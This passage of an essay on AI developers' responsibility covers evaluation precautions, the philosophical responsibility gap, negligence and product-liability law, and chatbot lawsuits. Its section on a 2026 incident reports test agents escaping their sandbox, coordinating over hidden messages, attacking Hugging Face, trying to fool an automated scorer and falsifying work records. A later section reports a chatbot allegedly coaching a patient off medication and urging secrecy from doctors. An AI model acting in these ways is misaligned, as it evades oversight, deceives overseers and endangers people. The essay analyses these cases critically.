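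The problem arises whenever a developer trains on the same measurement that it uses as evidence. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, the risk score depended only on the first word of a reply, so the model could have lowered its score by revealing the password later. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original revealed the password in 388 replies, and the trained version in none.

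A developer can check any of these methods with evidence that played no part in training. It can keep some compliance prompts out of training, use a monitor whose alarms never affect the reward, and compare stated confidence with results on new tasks. These checks won't catch every problem, particularly if a model can recognise tests, but a developer that hasn't run any has little reason to trust its own figures.

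### Which precautions would it be careless to omit?

Developers have little excuse for omitting a precaution that is well known, affordable and likely to work. Limits on permissions meet all three conditions. They come from ordinary computer security, they don't depend on understanding the model, and a small firm can apply them. Giving the repairs assistant unlimited spending power because it had behaved well in a demonstration would be careless. So would failing to retest it after a change of model, or giving it no way to pass a dangerous case to a person.

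Written specifications are less clear-cut. Large developers have shown that they can write them, train models on them and measure compliance, so a company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of people would need a good reason not to have one. A firm that makes a program for sorting photographs of leaking pipes could describe the program's behaviour in a paragraph. For either company, publishing a specification and never testing the model against it seems worse than publishing a shorter one that the model follows.

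Confidence scores and monitors are useful, but the evidence doesn't yet support relying on either alone where people could get hurt. It would be careless to let an agent act whenever it reports 90% confidence without checking how often it is right at that level. It is reasonable to require complete repeatability of a system that controls machinery. That requirement is probably excessive for a chatbot, provided its operator keeps records good enough to investigate a complaint.

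No one has yet tried forecastability training on a large commercial model, so it would be unfair to call a developer careless for omitting it today. That could change if the training works on such a model, and a developer that makes claims about one-in-a-billion failures already has reason to try it.

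## Does a system's unpredictability excuse its developer?

Carelessness is an ordinary reason for blame, but a developer can take every reasonable precaution and still not know what its system will do in a particular case. Some philosophers argue that if such a system then does harm, nobody deserves the blame. They call this a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The name comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. One of his examples is a robot dog, a toy that goes on learning in its owner's flat. It finds out that its battery lasts longer when it gallops, and one day it gallops into a small child and injures him. Nobody at the company programmed it to gallop. The argument that nobody is to blame goes like this:

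1. People are to blame for something only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't know or control its particular acts, which depend partly on what it has learned since it left them.
3. The machine's owner knows and controls no more than they do, and a machine can't deserve blame.
4. So when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody to blame.

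Matthias explains that an ordinary product's operating manual determines who has control of it. The manufacturer states how the product behaves, and anyone who uses it on those terms takes over the responsibility. If someone burns down his house with a normal candle, it is his own fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine whose behaviour changes in use. Some machines also have to make mistakes to learn. A lift that works out an office tower's traffic by trial and error will sometimes get it wrong, and an executive may miss a meeting after waiting half an hour for the lift.

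Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He thinks programmers who weren't negligent are not to blame, because the aircraft learns and chooses for itself. He compares them to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft isn't to blame either, because the officer didn't choose its target. Blaming the aircraft makes no sense, because blame implies that punishment is possible, and a machine can't suffer as punishment requires.

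Matthias and Sparrow draw opposite conclusions. Matthias thinks we can't do without learning machines, so morality and law have to find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone who can bear responsibility for the deaths, so armies shouldn't use such weapons. Neither treats the gap as permission for makers to do as they like.

Both wrote long before today's language models, which affects premise 2. The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after they are sold, because nobody can test them in their final form. The developer of a language model usually fixes the weights before release, so it can test the same model its customers will use. That model may still behave in ways nobody expected, especially if it works for hours and responds to its own earlier results. But its developer can rarely claim that the model learned the bad behaviour after release.

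### Knowing the kind of harm

Premise 1 may require too much knowledge. If the toymaker sells 50,000 robot dogs, and its tests suggest that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a child in a given year, it should expect about five injuries a year. It can hardly claim that these injuries are a surprise, even though it can't predict which children will be hurt.

Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, he writes, that doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help decide who is responsible. He is right that we can't predict one executive's wait from an average, but we don't usually need such a prediction to hold people responsible. Sparrow accepts this for artillery. An officer who orders long-range fire knows that some shells may land off target, and he is responsible for the people they kill.

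Sparrow thinks the comparison with artillery fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. But he also says that this kind of autonomy is more than unpredictability, and that the weapons of his day were still like artillery. So even on his view, unpredictability alone doesn't excuse a developer. The developer would have to show that the system made its own decision, in a sense Sparrow admits is somewhat mysterious.

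Matthias and Sparrow could give a stronger answer, which seems correct. Because the toymaker knows the rate of injury, it can't plead ignorance and is responsible for taking the risk, but taking a risk isn't always wrong. If the injuries are bruises and real dogs cause far worse ones, selling the toy may be reasonable, and the parents of the fifth child still have nobody to blame.

The kind of harm also has to be specific enough to suggest a precaution. Every developer knows its system might misbehave somehow, but that knowledge doesn't help it prevent anything. If the toymaker knows its dogs run at toddlers when the battery is low, it can limit their speed.

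### Ignorance that someone chose

A drunk driver who doesn't see a cyclist lacks both knowledge and control at the moment of the crash. We blame him anyway, because he had both when he decided to drink before driving home. Philosophers call this move tracing: they trace the blame back from the harmful act to an earlier choice. The toymaker also made earlier choices. It decided to let the dog go on learning in people's homes, how much to test it, and when to sell it. (Lawyers have a version of this argument, with complications of its own.)

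Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen at least roughly where the earlier choice might lead and had an acceptable alternative. The driver knew what alcohol does and could have taken a taxi.

Matthias questions whether makers of learning machines have such an alternative. He concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but a tower with 90 floors and 16 lifts needs software that adapts to changing traffic, so there may have been no safe system to sell instead. This defence is reasonable for machines that people need, but it doesn't help the toymaker, who could have sold a toy dog that couldn't learn to gallop.

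Sparrow would object that the more a machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to hold anyone responsible for what it does. But his comparison with parents is misleading, because grown children can take the blame themselves, which leaves no gap in responsibility. His comparison with child soldiers is better, because they make decisions but aren't fully responsible for them. He argues that their commanders don't control them, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for what they do. Most people would still condemn a commander for giving a child a rifle, whatever the child then did with it. Sparrow could reply that the commander is being blamed for arming children, not for each killing. That may be so, but a developer can likewise deserve blame for the way it released a system, even if it isn't to blame for each thing the system does.

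Tracing blame back to an earlier choice can also go too far. Every developer that trains a model has chosen a method with partly unpredictable results. If that choice were enough for blame, even the most careful developer would be to blame for everything its system did. Doctors who prescribe a new drug also act without full knowledge, and we don't condemn them if they had good reasons. So the developer is to blame only if the earlier choice was unreasonable at the time. If a week of affordable testing would have revealed the danger, the developer has little excuse for not knowing. If no available test would have revealed it, the developer took a risk that may have been reasonable.

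### Three ways to release a robot dog

The toymaker might sell its dog for small children without ever having tested it near a child. This would be reckless, and the company would deserve blame even though it didn't know the dog would gallop.

Now imagine that the company tests the dog for 5,000 hours around child-sized dummies before release, limits its speed and tells parents what the tests found. One day, a dog mistakes the reflection in a mirrored wardrobe for open floor and hits a boy who is sitting in front of it. Nobody had thought of mirrors, and suppose nobody could reasonably have been expected to. Then no one is to blame, as is the case in many accidents with ordinary machines. Matthias himself says that if a remotely controlled rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He is worried because learning machines will make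 such cases more common.

The company can also use this excuse only once. If it keeps selling the same dog after the first accident, it does so knowing about the problem with mirrors.

A warning can also come before any accident. Suppose a tester reports in March that a toy dog gallops when its battery is low. A manager thinks this is harmless, and the company starts selling the dog in May. Warnings are much easier to recognise once something has gone wrong, and the manager may have had 300 other reports on her desk, so it would be unfair to judge her by what everyone knows after an accident in June. But she knew that the toy was for children, and testing it with a low battery would have taken only an afternoon, so she should have asked for the test.

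The company may have passed a warning on to its customers. Sparrow thinks that when manufacturers make a weapon's limits clear, responsibility passes to the people who decide to use it. This is plausible for an army with its own experts. Parents who ignore a specific warning about low batteries may also share the blame, but a label saying that the dog "may behave unexpectedly" gives them nothing to act on. The child hasn't accepted any risk in either case.

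### Answering without taking the blame

Matthias begins his article with two meanings of responsibility. A responsible person may be someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or someone who rightly attracts reactions such as resentment and praise. Philosophers often call the first answerability. His argument about control is much more convincing for the second, because a company that couldn't control its dog can still explain why it let the dog learn, what it tested and why it thought the risk acceptable. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, though complex systems make it harder to tell who is responsible.

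An explanation of the release may not satisfy the boy's parents, who want to know why the dog ran at their son. Sparrow thinks the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were, and a machine's reasons may not be any person's reasons. This limits what answerability can achieve. The toymaker can still investigate, share what it finds and admit what it doesn't know.

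For this reason, some philosophers divide the responsibility gap into several gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain to the people affected what happened and why. In a public accountability gap, institutions fail to give the public an explanation they owe it. In an active responsibility gap, the people who ought to prevent harm don't know it's their job or can't do it. Matthias's argument mainly concerns culpability. Companies can do a lot about the other three, for example by keeping records and deciding in advance who may stop a test. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the single concept defective and replaces it with two, one about knowledge and one about control.

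Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous robots do. This partly meets Sparrow's worry about punishing an officer unfairly, because the officer would have agreed to take that risk. But agreeing doesn't make her guilty of a failure she couldn't have prevented. The proposal makes more sense if she promises to explain what happened and to put it right.

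### Does the gap matter?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He disagrees with both the pessimists who want to halt or scale back AI systems and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. Tracing supports him in many cases, because investigations often find a careless decision. Other philosophers even think that too many people, rather than none, are usually responsible for harm by AI. But the case of the boy in front of the mirror shows that sometimes nobody is to blame for a harm, even if this was already true of harm by simpler machines.

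Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but doesn't think we need to regard them as a problem. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap that leaves people unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This relies too heavily on the meaning of the words. If the boy's parents get an honest explanation, money for his treatment and a safer dog, all they lack is someone to resent. They may wish they had someone, but it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged them. A more practical worry is that companies will take less care if nobody ever gets the blame, which is a good reason to make them bear the costs.

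Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome. In a tragic choice, every option does something seriously wrong. For example, a doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator might feel less guilt if a machine decided, which could benefit her. The argument is weaker for the machine's developer, who had months to think about how it should rank patients and can explain the ranking to both families. Most failures of AI systems also aren't tragic choices. A robot dog that runs into a child, for instance, could have walked instead.

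### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Agents running on these models escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also got into part of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had told the agents to do any of this, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of it to a research model that the company never meant to release.

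The break-in resulted from a test, not a release. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need, as a duty to predict would require. But Hugging Face had no part in the experiment, so the duty to confine has to apply to testing too.

Much of what happened was surprising. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another research group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she had been wrong about. She had not expected the scale of the attack or the amount of messaging. She had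 assumed the agents wanted to steal answers to the test, but most were trying to find out how its automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and some tried to falsify the records of their work.

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by an unexpected combination of events, and as the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. If the company had a duty to foresee that hundreds of agents would work together against Hugging Face, it would have a good excuse for failing to do so.

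But OpenAI had already seen milder forms of the same behaviour. It calls cheating on tests, known as reward hacking, a long-standing problem that it has studied extensively. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents taking the same kind of test, and the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a service that supported the tests. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

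This makes the incident seem similar to the case of the dog that went on sale after a tester's report. When the tests resumed, people at OpenAI knew that agents had got past the limits of their environment, though they didn't know where the next ones would go. The company deserves some credit for its repairs, but they mostly dealt with the damaged service and not with the causes of the agents' behaviour.

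OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. Its blog post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", whereas the technical report says only that they "could have". The evidence seems to support the blog post's admission that the company fell short, since OpenAI's staff had identified both the agents and the test two weeks before the attack.

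### What OpenAI could have found out

OpenAI already used monitors to read models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying the incident, and METR did not check OpenAI's report. Even so, tracing seems to apply, because OpenAI could have known more by using a method it already had.

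The company ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, and filters that block hacking would have interfered with that. This reason would not justify omitting monitors, since an alarm can alert staff without limiting what the model attempts.

After the attack, OpenAI also learned a good deal from its own training and test records. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. During training of the main model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common, and training had sometimes rewarded them. So a lot of the uncertainty was epistemic, and OpenAI could have reduced it beforehand. It is hard to say how much an ordinary review would have found,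 though, because after the attack OpenAI knew what to look for.

It is harder to blame any individual heavily. One team had seen the message board in May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise that it existed or what the agents' communication meant. The staff on call in June had to judge an unfamiliar alarm. Perhaps none of them knew enough to see what was coming. If so, that was partly because information didn't reach the right people, and a company is responsible for how it passes on warnings. OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on who can stop a test. Responders are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false.

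On Sparrow's view, blaming the agents would achieve nothing unless they could suffer punishment, and it would distract from the people who could have stopped the test. Some people may still want to blame the agents, since many joined the attack after recognising that it went beyond their task, while a few refused.

Unpredictability therefore gives OpenAI an excuse for not foreseeing the form and scale of the attack, but a poor one for resuming the tests without better monitoring. Other developers will find it harder to use either excuse in future, because Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during tests (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

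This judgement relies heavily on what OpenAI chose to publish. METR looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, and its remit did not cover how OpenAI handled the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says nothing important was removed without a note. A full inquiry into May and June might make the company's decisions look better or worse.

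### What a developer owes when nobody is to blame

The careful toymaker did nothing wrong before its dog ran into the boy by the mirror, but it still has duties to predict, disclose, confine and answer, because none of them depends on guilt. It should test the dog with mirrors, look for similar problems, such as glass doors, and tell the other owners. If it can't fix the fault quickly, it should switch off galloping or take the dog off the market. It should also explain the accident to the boy's parents and pay for his treatment.

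The responsibility gap strengthens the duty to confine a system. If Sparrow is right that nobody could be responsible for what a machine does, that is a reason to keep the machine away from decisions about people's lives. Matthias's answer that we can't do without learning machines is more persuasive for a cancer-detection system in a region without specialists than for a toy. Even there, it supports only that use of the system.

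A company that did nothing wrong doesn't deserve punishment, but it still has to explain what happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants independent investigations to settle, including which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would address the causes. Investigators can answer all of these without deciding who is guilty.

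The company's duty to pay is more controversial. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways for society to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The boy would get his treatment either way, but if taxpayers covered every such accident, toymakers would have less reason to look for other hazards like the mirror. It seems better for the toymaker to pay and to include the expected cost in the price of the dog. The law already treats some products much this way through strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

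## Who is liable when nobody foresaw the particular harm?

Strict liability covers only some injuries. In the United States, people who blame an injury on someone else's carelessness usually sue for negligence, and such a claim can fail if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A developer can therefore argue that nobody could have known what its system would do. Whether this defence succeeds depends heavily on how the court describes the harm.

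Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital where an AI agent schedules operations. The agent gives a heart patient too low a priority for surgery, and he dies. To make the case more specific, suppose a nurse wrote in his notes that he "can't wait to go home". She meant he was restless, but the agent took it as a sign that he was nearly well. His widow sues the developer.

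### Duty, breach and proximate cause

The widow has to show that the developer owed her husband a duty of care, that it breached this duty by taking too little care, and that the breach led to his injury. She also has to show that the connection between the breach and the injury was close enough to count legally, a requirement called proximate cause. Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate cause, but in a different way for each.

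A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a judge who finds none can end the case before a jury hears it. In the most famous case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally made a package of fireworks fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen a danger to someone where she stood. Judge Andrews disagreed. He thought that people owe care to everyone, and that foreseeability belongs under proximate cause, which a jury considers. Most state courts still consider foreseeability when they decide on duty, but courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer do.

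On breach, the jury asks what a reasonable developer would have done, given how likely and how serious the harm was and which precautions were available. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand put the comparison as a formula. It is careless to omit a precaution if

$$B<P\times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden (the cost) of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. $P$ is the probability that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, so jurors are supposed to ignore what everyone learned from the accident.

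The developer need not have foreseen this particular death. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same dangers.

Proximate cause depends more on the actual injury. A Connecticut court asked whether it was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can fail here because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too unexpected, although courts have sometimes been generous to plaintiffs. In one old railway case, a collision sent an engine out of control round a circular track and into a second crash that injured a passenger, and the court held that his injury was foreseeable.

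### One death described in two ways

Both sides' lawyers will describe the harm truthfully, but the developer's will describe it narrowly and the widow's broadly. Nobody would have predicted that the agent would read "can't wait to go home" as a sign that a heart patient could wait for surgery. But anyone who has worked in a hospital could have predicted that a scheduling agent might give an urgent patient too low a priority.

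How narrowly the harm is described can decide whether the developer was careless. Suppose the developer could have tested the agent on several thousand old patient notes, that this would have cost $60,000 and caught nearly all such misreadings, and that the loss $L$ from a death is valued at $10 million. If $P$ is the chance that this particular phrase will ever kill a patient, say one in a million, then $P\times L$ is $10 and skipping the test was sensible. If $P$ is the chance that some misread note will kill a patient, say 2%, then $P\times L$ is $200,000 and skipping the test was careless.

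The broad figure is the right one here because a single test would have protected patients against all the misreadings. A court could choose among descriptions of the harm in other cases too, by asking which precaution the developer omitted and describing the harm as the kind that precaution would have prevented. This also rules out descriptions that are too broad. "An AI system might hurt someone" is foreseeable, but a developer couldn't tell from it which test to run.

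Some harms fall outside even a broad description of what was foreseeable. Suppose the agent ranks every patient correctly but sends so many messages that the hospital's network fails, a lift stops between floors, and a porter breaks his wrist climbing out. Testing the agent on patient notes would not have prevented his injury. A jury could therefore find that the developer was careless not to run that test and still reject the porter's claim.

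However, no rule requires judges to choose a description this way. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, whom Abungu cites, say it isn't clear how courts will decide whether an injury by an AI system was unforeseeable. Two judges could disagree about whether the same accident was foreseeable.

### Should unpredictability that developers chose count in their favour?

Several legal scholars think AI makes ordinary foreseeability tests hard to apply. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if even its developers can't. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that if nobody can forecast every way a system might cause harm, nobody knows which precautions would be enough.

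Abungu replies that developers chose this ignorance. Engineers always leave something out when they define a problem. Someone who designs a coffee machine, for example, doesn't consider where the beans and water come from. Abungu calls such decisions "abstraction choices". A developer that picks a large neural network over a simpler and more transparent model, such as a decision tree, gains accuracy but gives up some understanding of how the system works. He argues that it would be unfair to let the developer then use that lack of understanding to defeat an injured person's claim.

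His proposed reform is narrower than this argument might suggest. It applies to personal injury by agents that work with little or no human oversight, and only to claims against their developers. It also depends on how a state already handles duty:

- Courts in Oregon effectively presume that harm was foreseeable at this stage, so he would change nothing there.
- Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but can set it aside for reasons of policy. He would let them do so only in extraordinary circumstances, for instance where national security is at stake.
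- Courts in New York look closely at the facts of each case. He would have them treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable.

In New York, the developer could now argue that the scheduling error arose from an interaction between its agent and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer would have anticipated. That argument might end the widow's case without a trial. Under Abungu's rule, she would only need to show that the agent's malfunction caused her husband's death. A jury would then decide whether the developer had tested the agent properly and whether the death was closely enough related to the risk.

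The proposal seems right about who should decide. Whether $60,000 of testing would have revealed the problem is a question about evidence, and a judge who describes the harm as a misread phrase never considers that question. The argument from abstraction choices is less convincing. It works fairly well for hospital scheduling, where a developer could perhaps have used written rules or a decision tree. But a decision tree can't hold a conversation, so a chatbot developer's only transparent alternative was to build a different product. If choosing a neural network is always a fault, the argument no longer separates careful developers from careless ones and becomes an argument for strict liability.

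Abungu considers the related objection that the whole industry uses these methods, and answers that courts have often found an industry's customs too careless. That is true, but those courts could generally point to a safer practice that the industry had neglected.

Other scholars would interpret the existing tests broadly without relying on this argument. As Abungu reports, Gabriel Weil wants courts to hold developers liable at the proximate-cause stage if the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm wasn't. Maarten Herbosch thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and that negligence law needs some refinement but no overhaul. Their proposals would help the widow at a later stage, where Abungu leaves the law as it is.

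The main worry about all these proposals is open-ended liability. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, writing about negligence in general, argue that imposing duties without regard to foreseeability demands too much of people and won't make anyone more careful, since nobody can take precautions against something they can't anticipate. Abungu answers that juries would still consider foreseeability under breach and proximate cause, and that a broader duty might encourage developers to use more transparent designs. He gives a similar answer to the fear that his reform would discourage useful inventions. But a developer that wins before a jury has still paid for the trial. A small company might settle a weak claim to avoid that cost, or might not sell to hospitals at all.

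### Making developers show what they tested

The widow also faces the problem that the developer holds most of the evidence about what it could have known. Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people can't foresee how an AI system will go wrong, while the developers who could find out have little incentive to do so. If a developer tests its agent and finds that it misreads nurses' notes, a later death from that error is plainly foreseeable, but a developer that doesn't test can at least try to argue that nobody knew.

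Rane would change this by having courts presume, until someone proves otherwise, that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour and that nobody should use AI for decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published analyses of how its system behaves and fails, or with tests by independent experts on a representative sample of real uses. Outsiders would need to be able to check the data and code, if necessary under conditions that protect trade secrets. A new use of an approved system would need a new review.

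She also lists questions for judges: whether the tests reflected real use, whether anyone removed embarrassing results, who supplied the test data, and whether a person could override the system. In the hospital case, a judge who asked these questions would quickly learn whether the developer had tested the agent on real notes by busy nurses or only on tidy examples.

This seems a better response to unequal knowledge than asking the widow to prove what the developer could have found out. But Rane overstates how little developers disclose when she writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. OpenAI has published forecasts of misbehaviour and rates of compliance with its Model Spec. In proposing a presumption against high-stakes use, Rane also overlooks the risks of not using the agent. If it makes half as many fatal mistakes as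 the overworked staff it replaces, keeping it out of the hospital would lead to more deaths, so evidence that it is safer than the staff should also count as a rebuttal.

### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, the widow would not have to prove that the developer was careless. American law imposes it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Courts generally ask whether the activity creates a high risk of serious harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon. A quarry that breaks a neighbour's windows by blasting rock has to pay for them, however careful it was. Foreseeability still matters, because people must know that the activity is dangerous, but nobody needs to foresee the path of a particular stone.

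Running a hospital's scheduling software is unlikely to qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, because such software is common and careful use can keep the risk fairly low. Testing how well a swarm of agents can break into computer systems comes closer, especially after the attack on Hugging Face, although strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities traditionally concerns physical harm. If courts did extend it to AI, developers would pay for accidents that no test could have revealed. They would then have a reason to look for hazards that nobody yet expects them to look for, and to avoid some activities altogether.

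Product liability is more relevant to most AI systems. American law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as one cracked bottle among thousands of good ones, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, so every bottle has it. To prove one, the injured person in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. California also lets people prove one by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use. The third kind is a failure to warn of a danger that the maker knew about or could have discovered.

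Strict liability is therefore often less strict than it sounds when the product is a trained model. Every customer of the scheduling agent gets the same weights, so the widow would probably claim a design defect, and in many states the developer could again argue about which risks were foreseeable. She would still gain something, because the argument would be more about whether the agent was safe enough and what safer alternative the developer could have sold, and less about how the developer's staff behaved.

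She would also have to show that the agent is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that product liability traditionally covers tangible products, not services, and argues that California should extend it to features of social media platforms. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If judges accept that description, product liability claims over ChatGPT could fail without anyone deciding whether it was safe.

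### Blaming the machine in California

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. So the hospital developer can't deny responsibility before a Californian jury by arguing that the agent made its own decision.

The law rejects the idea that a machine's independence can break the link between a company and a harm (the moral version of this idea is the responsibility gap). But it expressly lets defendants present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The developer may still argue that no reasonable company would have anticipated the misreading, and the widow has to prove negligence or a defect as before, because the law creates no new ground for suing.

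AB 316 may not change many verdicts, since an AI system can't be a defendant and companies have better arguments. In the chatbot suits, for example, OpenAI's main arguments concern how people used ChatGPT and what the company could have known, and the law permits both.

### What the chatbot suits have decided so far

The suits so far mostly concern conversations, and they have produced many allegations, a few preliminary rulings and at least one settlement.

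In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become emotionally dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. She alleged that the chatbot had encouraged his isolation and reinforced his thoughts of self-harm. In May 2025, a federal court allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits of those claims. Último Segundo's *Família processa OpenAI após IA mandar jovem parar tratamento* (2026) names Character.AI and Google as parties to the settlement.

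Lawyers disagree about what the Florida court decided. Mondaq reports that the court left open whether the chatbot was a product, while The National Law Review reports that the court treated it as one because the mother's allegations concerned specific design features. The difference is less important than it looks, because at that stage a judge asks only whether a claim could succeed if the allegations are true. Even a clear statement that the chatbot was a product would have settled little about what a jury would find or what other courts should do.

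In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company suggests Adam's "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT as one cause of the harm. In February 2026, a Californian court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including this one. One court therefore manages them together, but the coordination doesn't decide whether any of the claims is valid.

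The coordinated cases also show how families try to avoid the argument about reasonable care. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion that describes eight of them. Four rely on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness, and cite California's law against deliberately encouraging suicide. Showing that a company did this deliberately may be hard when nobody there knew about the conversation.

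The suit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, is one of the clearest tests of foreseeability so far. Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o, an older model behind ChatGPT, designed a schedule that took her from 400 milligrams a day of her anti-seizure drug to none in about 25 days, and urged her to keep this from her doctors. She died in February, and the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* lists claims of negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence. As of late October, OpenAI had not answered in court and no court had ruled on the allegations. The company called the case heartbreaking, and said it had withdrawn the model and that newer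 ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help.

OpenAI could describe this harm narrowly, as a detailed plan to stop one drug combined with advice to conceal it. Described broadly, as harmful advice about prescription drugs, the harm was plainly foreseeable. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Its Model Spec also contains guidance against giving regulated medical advice, so the company had thought about this kind of problem.

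The family's lawyers also use the Model Spec to argue that a safer design was available. It makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives its medical guidance lower authority. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the lawyers write. The comparison is a good way to show that an alternative design existed, but it doesn't prove that the alternative was better overall. A complete ban on medication advice might have protected Wan, but it would also stop the chatbot from telling someone not to double a missed dose. A rule against helping people stop a prescribed drug without their doctor's knowledge would be narrower and easier to defend.

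Even if the harm was foreseeable, the Wan family must prove that ChatGPT caused it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?* quotes John Wihbey, a media scholar at Northeastern University, as saying it is "not that easy to prove" how a technology harmed an individual. The Wan family may have better evidence than most. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and the chatbot and found that she had expressed concern at least 158 times about reducing the drug. OpenAI could still argue that she already wanted to stop taking it because she feared it affected her speech in job interviews.

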